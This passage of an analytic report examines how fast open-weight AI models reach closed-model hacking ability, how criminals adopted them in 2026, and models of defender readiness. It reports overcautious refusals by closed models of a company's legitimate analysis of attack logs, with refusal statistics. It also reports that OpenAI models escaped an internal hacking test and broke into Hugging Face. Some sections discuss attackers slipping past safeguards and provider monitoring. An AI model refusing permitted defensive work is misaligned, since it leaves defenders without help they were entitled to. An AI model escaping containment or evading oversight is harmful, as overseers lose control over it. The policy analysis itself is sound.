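The draft treats open-weight models more leniently. According to another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

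The exemption covers weights that people can already download. A new model isn't public yet, so if it falls under one of the restricted categories, its developer would presumably need the simplified licence first. That could add days or weeks between the model's hosted launch and the release of its weights, and a refusal could prevent the weights from ever being released. Foreign customers could keep using the hosted version, but its provider could monitor and ban them. The rules could therefore lengthen the lag for unrestricted actors without much affecting anyone else.

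The draft's effect depends largely on whether officials would treat a general coding model that happens to be good at hacking as a vulnerability-discovery tool. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after it appeared.

If China held back new weights, attackers would have to rely on the best Western ones. At launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above Meta's new Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Raschka found no open-weight model above K3.1 Pro on that index by 3 December. By then, the French company Mistral had released the weights of its Large 4, and Amazon had released Ergo, which *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) describes as an American alternative to Chinese models.

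By Raschka's figures, open-weight users would also have been about twelve weeks further behind in general ability without Chinese models. The Chinese model K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from the start of September, while the non-Chinese model Ergo matched one from early June. The difference in hacking ability could be larger or smaller, since it depends on how much security material each developer leaves in the training data.

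## What recorded attacks show about criminals' access

Under the planning rule, criminals gain access when a model's weights are published, but the attacks of 2026 only loosely fit this rule. At least one low-skilled hacker got what he needed from closed models. When AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn, many attackers chose cheap models over the most capable ones, and some depended on access that a provider could have cut off.

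### A low-skilled hacker with closed models

According to flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, on 16 June 2026 the security researchers OALABS published the logs of an amateur hacker in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies. He used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in late November and mid-December 2025. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* says he gave vague instructions and the models supplied most of the structure and technical skill. OALABS worked from a copy of his files on a hacked server.

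The attacks came before mid-June, so probably before any open-weight model could match Opus 4.5 at this kind of work. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to match it on a simulated company network, in mid-June, although DeepSeek's V4-Pro had matched it on short tasks in April.

He may not have needed such a good model. Uren thinks that by June the attacker could have got the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. An open-weight model can be good enough for easy targets without matching the closed models criminals use.

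The providers' safeguards never stopped him for long. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren points out that legitimate security testers ask for the same things, so a provider can't recognise a criminal without knowing more about the customer. Anthropic has since tightened its safeguards, so the case is better evidence about access to the closed models of late 2025 than to their successors.

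### Saxe's argument about surveillance

Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, suggests why more criminals didn't misuse closed models if it was this easy. An attacker might keep opening new accounts and talk a model into helping, but the provider would still have a log of the attacker's targets, tools and aims, which defenders could later learn. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents.

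Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed the risk because it was the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself, something Opus 4.5 had been able to do since November. An attacker could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. Saxe expected a black market in private access to such models and in harnesses for them, and thought attackers would probably automate much of their work before the end of the year.

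One reader of Saxe's post wondered why malicious users hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which seemed powerful enough. The reader suggested that large models are hard to run privately and that outside hosts might monitor their customers. This explanation would support Saxe's point about surveillance, but it also applies to GLM-5.2, because few petty criminals own the eight H200 GPUs needed to run it.

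The hacker in the OALABS case clearly wasn't afraid of logs, but he was careless, and Saxe's deterrent should work best on careful attackers with more to lose. If so, surveillance may have held back professional gangs more than the low-skilled criminals covered by a finding of criminal-tier uplift.

### The rise since September

In the first three months after GLM-5.2's release, there was little public sign of the change Saxe expected. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

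Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since that same month, September. It reported the rise on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which Martin (2026) covers in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining harnesses built for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell illicit access to models that someone else hosts. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

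The attacks exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It still described an "uplift in capability", because the harnesses work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. This counts as uplift because someone who can attack many more targets for the same money achieves more, even if none of the steps is new. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the victims suffered anything from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw.

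ARTEX, a harness that a Chinese engineer published for anyone to download, drew the most attention. It contains no model of its own and works with closed or open-weight models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that it was released in July and was being abused by August. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

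ARTEX's developer removed the original on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. In early November, Lake (2026, *ARTEX*) counted 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel visible on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, so the count measures how far the tool had spread, not how many people were attacking with it.

Both criminals and state-linked groups used ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that Storm-3358, a group that hacks for money, began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Three weeks later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed Storm-3358 alongside Salt Typhoon and other state-linked groups, which were using the tool to speed up work they already did.

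### Which models the attackers chose

The FBI's alert is the best evidence of which models attackers use, because it draws on analysis of ARTEX installations they controlled. The most common models were Chinese, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and price, and to their lack of visible safeguards when users presented their work as security testing.

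CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also identifies DeepSeek, along with another commercial model, in a spying campaign. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Johnson quotes Loui describing the DeepSeek models as older ones with safeguards that are "easy to overcome". In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and used a way in within 90 minutes. Johnson does not name the model behind that agent.

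Saxe was right that attackers would automate their work in 2026 and that harnesses would matter. The argument fits less well with the timing, because the rise began about three months after GLM-5.2's release, and with the choice of model, because the attackers in the FBI's analysis mostly used a cheaper family.

It is also unclear how many of these attackers were hiding from a provider. ARTEX connects to outside model services, and the FBI does not say how many attackers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines and how many paid for hosted access. Those who paid weren't unrestricted actors, even though they used an open-weight model, and when hosted access began would have mattered more to them than when the weights were published.

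Other attackers stole their access. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports Amazon's finding that groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to reach AI models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the computing behind further thefts. Surveillance is less of a deterrent in such cases because a provider's logs would lead first to the victim whose key was stolen. However, a classifier still screens each request, even when the access is stolen or resold.

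This evidence is biased against Saxe's view because investigators can examine only the installations they find, and secretive attackers are less likely to leave theirs exposed. Careful groups may have moved to a private copy of GLM-5.2 in June without anyone noticing. The evidence since then suggests that many attackers didn't need private weights, but it can't rule out that the most cautious ones did.

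### From published weights to widespread use

Criminals take time to adopt a model after its weights come out, and widespread adoption takes longer. In 2026, the DeepSeek Flash family offers the best chance to estimate these intervals, although the FBI does not say which versions attackers used. The estimate below assumes that the attackers' Flash models came out in April, when DeepSeek released V4-Pro.

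| Event | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | DeepSeek's V4 release, if it included the Flash models | April 2026 |
| First criminal use | ARTEX abuse reported by the FBI, then Storm-3358's attacks | August to October 2026 |
| Widespread criminal use | The NCSC's marked rise, then reports of faster growth | September to November 2026 |

Based on these dates, criminals first used the models four to six months after publication, and use became widespread after five to seven months. The range for first use is wide because the FBI's August date covers malicious users in general, while the Storm-3358 date is for a group that was definitely after money.

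There is no agreed threshold for widespread use. The NCSC's account supports dating it to September. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) supports a later date, from October onward. It describes campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports "explosive growth" in successful attacks during the first three weeks of November. By the start of December, some security companies were turning away clients because they lacked the staff to handle the rise, although Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, found that others in the industry disagreed.

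These intervals are more likely to be too long than too short. Criminals could have used a Flash model for months before anyone caught them. If they used a later version, such as V4.1-Flash, less time passed between its release and the attacks, and the first interval could be only a few weeks.

The interval is much shorter when measured from the release of the harness, ARTEX. Attackers were abusing it by August, within about two months, and the wider rise began in September. If Flash models had been available since April, perhaps what attackers lacked was a convenient harness. In that case, the next capable open-weight model could spread among criminals faster, because they already have software to run it.

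The order of events can't establish what caused the rise that began in September. GLM-5.2, ARTEX and the weights of Kimi K3 all appeared between mid-June and the end of July, and Z.ai had promised the weights of GLM-5.3 by 28 August. Any of them could have contributed. Better detection could also explain part of the rise, since security companies began publishing the typical traces of ARTEX in the autumn and victims then knew what to look for. Evidence that attackers used a particular model would support a causal claim much better than a release date, and so far that evidence mostly points to DeepSeek.

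### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that little had changed after an open-weight model reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and its weights had been public for over a month. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. In Lambert's view, incidents would have increased, but the change would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends.

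Then, in what some people called Black October, researchers disclosed a large number of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, and reports of hacks increased. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" understated how expensive and turbulent the period ahead would be for the software industry, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not disaster.

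Lambert attributes Black October to AI models in general, which help both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities, rather than to open weights in particular. Lambert also uses Epoch AI's Firefox attack, built with GLM-5.3, to show how much a criminal must still do to turn a vulnerability into actual harm, including setting up a website and getting people to visit it.

The original argument relied too much on the lack of public evidence in the first month. The FBI issued its alert in mid-November about abuse since August, and the NCSC reported in late November a rise that had begun in September. With delays of two or three months, the lack of public evidence in early October was a poor guide to how criminals were using GLM-5.3.

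The later evidence still fits much of what Lambert predicted. The NCSC describes familiar attacks that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is close to the acceleration Lambert predicted. Most of the attackers in the FBI's analysis used DeepSeek's Flash models, so the rise might have happened without GLM-5.3. This is less reassuring about the future, because criminals who adopt new models slowly may not yet have started using the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming.

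### Which attacks become public

When the provider of a closed model catches a criminal using it, the provider can publish a report that names the model. No provider can do this for a model downloaded and run on a private machine. Investigators usually need the attacker's own files to identify the model, because several models could have produced the activity they see on the victim's network. Investigators had access to such files in both the OALABS case and the FBI's analysis.

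Counts of published cases will tend to overstate the share of attacks that use closed models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* makes this point about Anthropic's reports. Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose open-weight ones to avoid being watched. Anthropic's evidence that AI let low-skilled attackers work at a much higher level is still useful, but it doesn't show how many others did the same with downloaded models.

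ARTEX is an exception, because it generates a lot of conspicuous network traffic and sometimes leaves its own name in it. Investigators could find many installations and see which models they used without help from a provider, and Chinese models were used far more than others. The NCSC warns that future harnesses may be stealthier. If they are, investigators will probably take longer to notice when criminals adopt a new open-weight model, and the first public report will be a worse guide to the date of first use.

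## Mathematical models of delay and preparation

The planning rule estimates when unrestricted actors will get a capability, but not how many defenders will be ready by then. The number ready depends on how fast defenders work and whether attackers find another route first. Researchers described this race in words before anyone tried to quantify it.

### Leaders, followers and the time between them

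*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of improvements in compute efficiency. The "access effect" is that smaller developers can catch up. The "performance effect" is that the biggest spender can build a stronger model for the same money, so it tends to stay the first to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones. Defenders can therefore expect some warning before smaller developers' models have those abilities.

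The time between discovery and spread is a "critical period" in which the leader can warn governments and use its stronger model for defence. Defence works less well if some task favours the attacker so heavily that a better model doesn't help the defender. It also works less well near a performance ceiling, where the leader can hardly improve and the followers catch up. The leader might then have to rely on running many more copies of its model than the attackers can afford.

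In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier and widely available models an "adaptation buffer". Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. A government can watch the few companies at the frontier, but containing a fixed ability is much harder because the computing power needed to reproduce it keeps falling, often from a world-class cluster to a gaming computer within a couple of years. Toner concludes that governments should delay the spread a little and use the time to prepare.

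The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be before any closed model has it. Defenders therefore gain time if the ability is foreseen earlier or if open-weight models take longer to match it. If testers see an ability coming three months before a closed model shows it, a four-month lag gives defenders seven months to prepare. Much of that preparation needs no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure or planning how to recover from an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a similar aim, to reduce the harm from an ability that has already spread.

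Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and that a new technique for using models already in circulation could end the buffer early.

### Three groups and four release policies

Commey turned these ideas into a mathematical model with three groups in July 2026. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or buy access through an intermediary. Defenders are a large, scattered population of software maintainers and organisations, many of which cannot get a model in any of these ways. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Commey compares four policies for a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence.

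| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Only users whom the provider admits and can monitor |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders now, everyone at time τ |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone now, with refusals that skilled users can remove |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone now |

While the model is restricted, each group looks for a substitute, meaning any other route to an adequate capability. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate, λ. If λ is 0.5 per year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two years, and a group that has already searched for a year without success still faces an average wait of two more. When a group has several independent routes, their rates add. If two routes each take two years on average, the first to open takes one year on average.

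Commey's starting values, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

### Release lag, access and use

Commey argues against taking λ from the measured lag of 4 to 7 months, because release lag, an actor's substitution time, and a deployed attack or defence are different things. Release lag compares two models, but substitution time depends on the particular group and can be shorter than the lag if the group steals the closed model, or longer if it can't run the open-weight one. For example, Moonshot recommended running Kimi K3's weights on at least 64 AI processors, so a small hospital could download the weights but not run them.

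Access doesn't immediately produce an attack or a defence. An attacker still has to choose targets, get in and avoid discovery, and a defender has to check a patch, distribute it and get people to install it. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real release decision would need, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

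### The chance that selected defenders finish first

Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets it at time τ. The defenders have an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that they finish at a constant rate μ, and the chance of success follows in four steps:

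1. The chance that the defenders are still working at time t is e^(−μt).
2. The chance that the adversaries are still searching at time t is e^(−λt).
3. The chance that the defenders finish in the next instant, with the adversaries still searching, is therefore μ × e^(−μt) × e^(−λt) times the length of that instant.
4. Adding up every instant from zero to τ gives the total.

> chance of success = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

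The first factor is the chance that, if one side finishes before the public release, it is the defenders. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the release.

Suppose the defenders take six months on average, so μ is 2 a year. The adversaries' λ is 0.95 a year, and the window lasts half a year.

> 2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−2.95 × 0.5)) = 0.678 × 0.771 = about 52%

The adversaries find a substitute first about 25% of the time. In the remaining 23%, the public release arrives before either side has finished.

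Speeding up the defenders helps more than keeping the model private for longer. Doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success to 64%, and no window can raise it above 68%, because the adversaries sometimes finish first. Keeping the original window but halving the defenders' average time to three months raises the chance to 74%. In Commey's extreme case, where defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, the chance of success with a one-year window is only 11%.

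A λ of 0.95 may be too favorable to defenders. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, an adversary who can run the largest open-weight models doesn't need to steal the closed model or get access through an intermediary. In 2026, open-weight models took 4 to 7 months to catch up. If adversaries find a substitute after six months on average, the chance falls from 52% to 43%.

### A fixed deadline

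Petty criminals without another route can't get the capability until someone publishes the weights. For them, λ is zero and the formula shrinks to:

> share of defenders ready = 1 − e^(−lag ÷ average deployment time)

This model treats the lag as a fixed deadline and gives the expected share of defenders who finish deploying by then. With an average deployment time of six months, about 81% are ready after 10 months, 69% after 7 and 49% after 4. AISI measured lags of up to 10 months in 2025 and gave a range of 4 to 7 months in July 2026. A lag of 4 months instead of 7 would leave another fifth of defenders unprepared.

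Defenders would have to cut their average deployment time from six months to about two and a half for 81% of them to be ready within four months. If late disclosure leaves them only two of those four months and the average stays at six, only 28% are ready.

Defenders might also plan around a forecast that proves too long. According to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Claude Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. Under the formula, 63% of defenders would be ready after 6 months and 86% after 12. But GLM-5.3 achieved its first browser exploits in less than five months, when about 54% of defenders would be ready.

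### Whom restriction delays

Restricting a model keeps its capability only from people who can't get it elsewhere. Commey measures this by each group's chance of having found a substitute by a given date, since releasing the model would raise that chance to 100%. The table uses Commey's starting rates and a date one year away. For opportunistic attackers, Commey considers a rate near zero.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | What immediate release would add |
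|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

On these figures, restriction withholds more from defenders than from sophisticated adversaries. This holds whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster and the capability is equally useful to both. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes much faster. For example, at rates of 1.5 a year for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release would add 22 points for defenders and 82 for adversaries. It can also reverse if the capability is far more useful for attack than for defence.

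Opportunistic attackers gain the most from the release of open weights, so the release date matters most for them. Their true rate of gaining access by other routes isn't zero, since some low-skilled criminals have used closed models directly or through illicit resellers. But even if they found another route after two years on average, release would still add 61 points for them, more than for either of the other groups.

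This doesn't settle whether a laboratory should publish, because the best policy depends on the assumptions. Commey compared the policies at 2,048 combinations of assumptions, including how much opportunistic misuse costs society. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations where that cost was lowest and in 38.2% of those where it was highest. Its overall share also rose from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey let the assumptions vary more widely. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose, so they aren't the odds that a policy is right. They do suggest that the case for restricting access depends heavily on preventing opportunistic misuse.

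### Hugging Face's locked-out investigators

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stole passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped an internal hacking test run with reduced safeguards.

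The team finished the work in hours instead of the usual days, using GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside provider. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 about a month earlier. In May the investigators would have had to use a weaker open-weight model, and nobody has tested whether it would have been good enough.

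As in the Addis Ababa case, the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker by the request alone. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. This suggests that Hugging Face's experience wasn't just bad luck, though one benchmark can't show how often models refuse defenders in practice.

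Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, though this is easier for Hugging Face than for a small firm. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That is reasonable, because the same refusals would have hindered a petty criminal without a server to run GLM-5.2.

Governments can also cut off defenders' access to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a US government order of June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

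### Constant rates

The percentages above assume that defenders finish at a steady rate from the first day. Real organisations need some minimum time to test a change, and some are much slower than others. All the cases in the table have an average finishing time of six months, but the times are distributed differently. In the third column, nobody can finish in the first two months, and the rest of the work takes four months on average. The last two columns split the defenders into a fast half that takes two months on average and a slow half that takes ten.

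| Lag | Steady rate | Two-month minimum | Fast half | Slow half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 81% | 86% | 99% | 63% |
| 7 months | 69% | 71% | 97% | 50% |
| 4 months | 49% | 39% | 86% | 33% |

If preparation takes a minimum time, a short lag does more damage than the simple formula suggests. Differences between organisations matter even more for petty crime, because opportunistic attackers can look for organisations that are still exposed. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up. An average that includes large banks and technology firms would make those companies look safer than they are.

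Real defenders have sometimes been far slower than a six-month average. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, was a defender-first window much like Commey's. By 22 May, Anthropic's own tally showed that it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97. Openwall (2026), a project that runs security mailing lists, quotes the tally. If fixes came at a steady rate and took six months on average, the projects would have fixed about 660 of the remaining 1,499 by early September. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's records about five months into the project and counted only 202 fixes in all.

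If the two counts are comparable, the projects fixed 105 more vulnerabilities in three and a half months. At that pace, fixes would take about four years on average, and only about 14% of vulnerabilities would have one within seven months. The true figure is probably higher for the vulnerabilities that matter most, since maintainers can fix those first, and Anthropic may not have heard of every fix. But a fix doesn't protect anyone until users install it.

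The bottleneck is the queue of vulnerabilities waiting to be fixed. Aspen Digital reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they didn't have enough people to design the fixes. A constant rate can't represent this, because each new finding makes the others wait longer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, however, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview before Anthropic offered a model of that class to the public. Better bug-finding models therefore give a well-staffed team a head start but may only lengthen a volunteer project's backlog. Anthropic has since said that it will steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

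### Independent actors

Commey also assumes that one group's progress doesn't affect another's, but a published patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. Landolt and colleagues include this in a rival model, in which a laboratory decides when to give each side a new AI model. Defenders must find a flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Working backwards used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. When selected defenders ship their fixes, they may therefore speed up attacks on everyone who hasn't installed them yet.

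In Landolt and colleagues' mathematical model, giving attackers and defenders the same AI model at once doesn't help defenders and can hurt them, because attackers have a shorter path and still finish first. Giving defenders a head start with the AI model does help. The numbers are uncertain, though, because a panel of language models estimated how good each side would be at each step.

Published weights violate the independence assumption more directly, because one release gives every group a substitute on the same day. GLM-5.2 became available to Hugging Face's investigators and to any attacker with enough hardware at the same moment. Separate random waiting times can't represent such a release, which is the event that matters most for opportunistic criminals. The fixed-deadline formula represents it better.

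### All-or-nothing access

In Commey's model, an actor either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, but Hugging Face was somewhere in between. It could use the hosted models for ordinary work but not for the attack logs, and after the incident OpenAI admitted it to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Defenders could get access through such programmes without waiting for a public release, provided they can prove their identity quickly enough during an emergency.

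An open-weight model can also be good enough to replace a closed one for one job but not another, so both formulas need a separate calculation for each capability. A company that wanted to analyse attack logs on its own machines could do so from June 2026. A company that wanted a model to build complete browser exploits, to find out which of its bugs were dangerous, had to wait for GLM-5.3.

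## Setting the date when an uplift finding applies to criminals

When testers report that a closed model would materially help petty criminals, defenders can turn the finding into a date in seven steps:

1. State the capability and the attacker that the finding concerns.
2. Choose a test that stands for the capability.
3. Take a range of lags from the same kind of test and add it to the date when the closed model showed the capability.
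4. Add the time criminals take to adopt a model they can download.
5. Check whether they could get the capability sooner by another route.
6. Compare the result with the time that defences take to put in place.
7. Test again when a strong open-weight model appears.

For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in April 2026. Open-weight models have since caught up in several respects, so the predicted dates can be checked.

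### Describing the attacker

Zhang compares a written description of the attacker to the analysis plan that medical researchers fix before a trial. The description stops testers from deciding after the test which attacker their result applies to. The table uses Zhang's six attributes to describe a hypothetical petty criminal and shows whether AISI's test suits that person.

| Attribute | The criminal | Does the test fit? |
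|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can install software and follow a guide | Yes, the model works alone |
| Prior knowledge | No security training | Partly, since experts wrote the model's instructions |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Yes |
| Infrastructure | A laptop and a rented server | Yes, for a hosted model |
| Money | A few hundred dollars | Probably, since a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 |
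| Time | A few weeks | Yes |

The test matches this attacker's situation fairly well, except at the start. AISI places the model inside the network, while a real criminal has to get in first, for example by buying a stolen password. The finding therefore applies to criminals who are already inside a small, weakly defended network.

AISI's finding also covers only what Mythos Preview can do by itself, not how much it helps people. AISI reported that the model could exploit vulnerabilities on its own in tasks that would take human professionals days. If an uplift trial on the same network found that 7 of 20 novices succeeded with the model and 1 of 20 without it, the uplift would be 30 percentage points. Mythos Preview's 3 complete attacks in 10 runs can't be converted into an uplift figure, because a novice might do better than the model alone, by noticing that it is stuck and restarting it,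 or worse, by giving it a bad instruction.

The hacker in Addis Ababa shows how far the two measures can diverge. He succeeded with older models, although no model before Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Older models already gave low-skilled criminals real help against easy targets. Mythos Preview added the ability to attack a whole network without human direction, and the date worked out below applies only to that ability.

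### Working out the date

AISI measured lags of 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models of spring 2026 and 6 to 10 months for those of 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so at a lag of 4 to 10 months, an open-weight model would match it between 7 August 2026 and 7 February 2027.

The lag should come from the same kind of test and the same kind of match as the uplift finding. AISI's lags on company networks were nearly seven months or longer, but those figures are based on average progress. For petty criminals the first complete attack matters more, so it is safer to keep the four months that AISI found on single tasks as the short end of the range.

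Criminals seem to have taken four to six months to start using DeepSeek's Flash models, but they might need only weeks now that they have a convenient harness. Adding a few weeks to the early date and six months to the late one puts first criminal use between late August 2026 and August 2027. This wider range can help decide how many incident responders to hire and when. Defenders should aim to close security holes by the date of access rather than the date of first use, because investigators usually discover the first use of a model some time after it happens.

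In this case, an earlier route opened in April, when OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. AISI announced on 30 April that this model too had completed The Last Ones, and Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so its release didn't give criminals unrestricted use of it. But a planner worried about any criminal use would have had to count from April, with no lag.

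To compare the date with the time defences take, work backwards:

> latest safe start = earliest likely date of access − time the defence takes

The earliest likely date for Mythos Preview was 7 August. A three-month job had to start by 7 May, one month after Anthropic announced the model. A nine-month job, such as replacing old equipment, had to start in November 2025, five months before the announcement. Organisations have to start such slow work in expectation of better models, before there is a finding. They also shouldn't count on AI to shorten the work much. According to Martin, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

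The last step, retesting, is cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If a model completes the attack one time in ten, testers need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,300 with GLM-5.2 and $35 with V4-Pro, not counting staff time.

### Checking the rule against 2026

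The table compares three deadlines, counted from 7 April, with the dates when developers published or had promised the weights. "Late" means that defenders who met the deadline would have been ready only after the weights came out.

| Open-weight match | Weights | Ready in 4 months (7 August) | Ready in 6 months (7 October) | Ready in 7 months (7 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones once | 27 July | 11 days late | 72 days late | 103 days late |
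| GLM-5.3 builds complete browser exploits | By 28 August | 21 days early | 40 days late | 71 days late |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro performs like Claude Mythos 5 | 5 November | 90 days early | 29 days early | 2 days late |

Two of the three matches fall within the range of 4 to 10 months, and Kimi K3's falls just outside it. For the exact event in the example, a complete run of The Last Ones, even the earliest date the rule gave was slightly too late.

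The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is less direct than for the other models in the table, because AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on newer networks rather than with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and was probably at least as capable, so a model that performs like Mythos 5 has presumably caught up with Mythos Preview too. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have caught up before the date in the table, since nobody could test it before October.

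The comparison also makes the rule look more accurate than it would have been in April, because the four-month lag comes from tests that AISI published in July. A planner in April who used the lags AISI had measured in 2025, which were 6 to 10 months, would have expected a match between October and February. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both arrived before October. When AISI published the shorter lag, at most about three weeks remained until 7 August, and Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.

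Forecasts made at the time also either overestimated the lag or were too vague to plan by. Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which would mean October at the earliest. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That was right, but a hospital would need a more specific date to schedule an upgrade.

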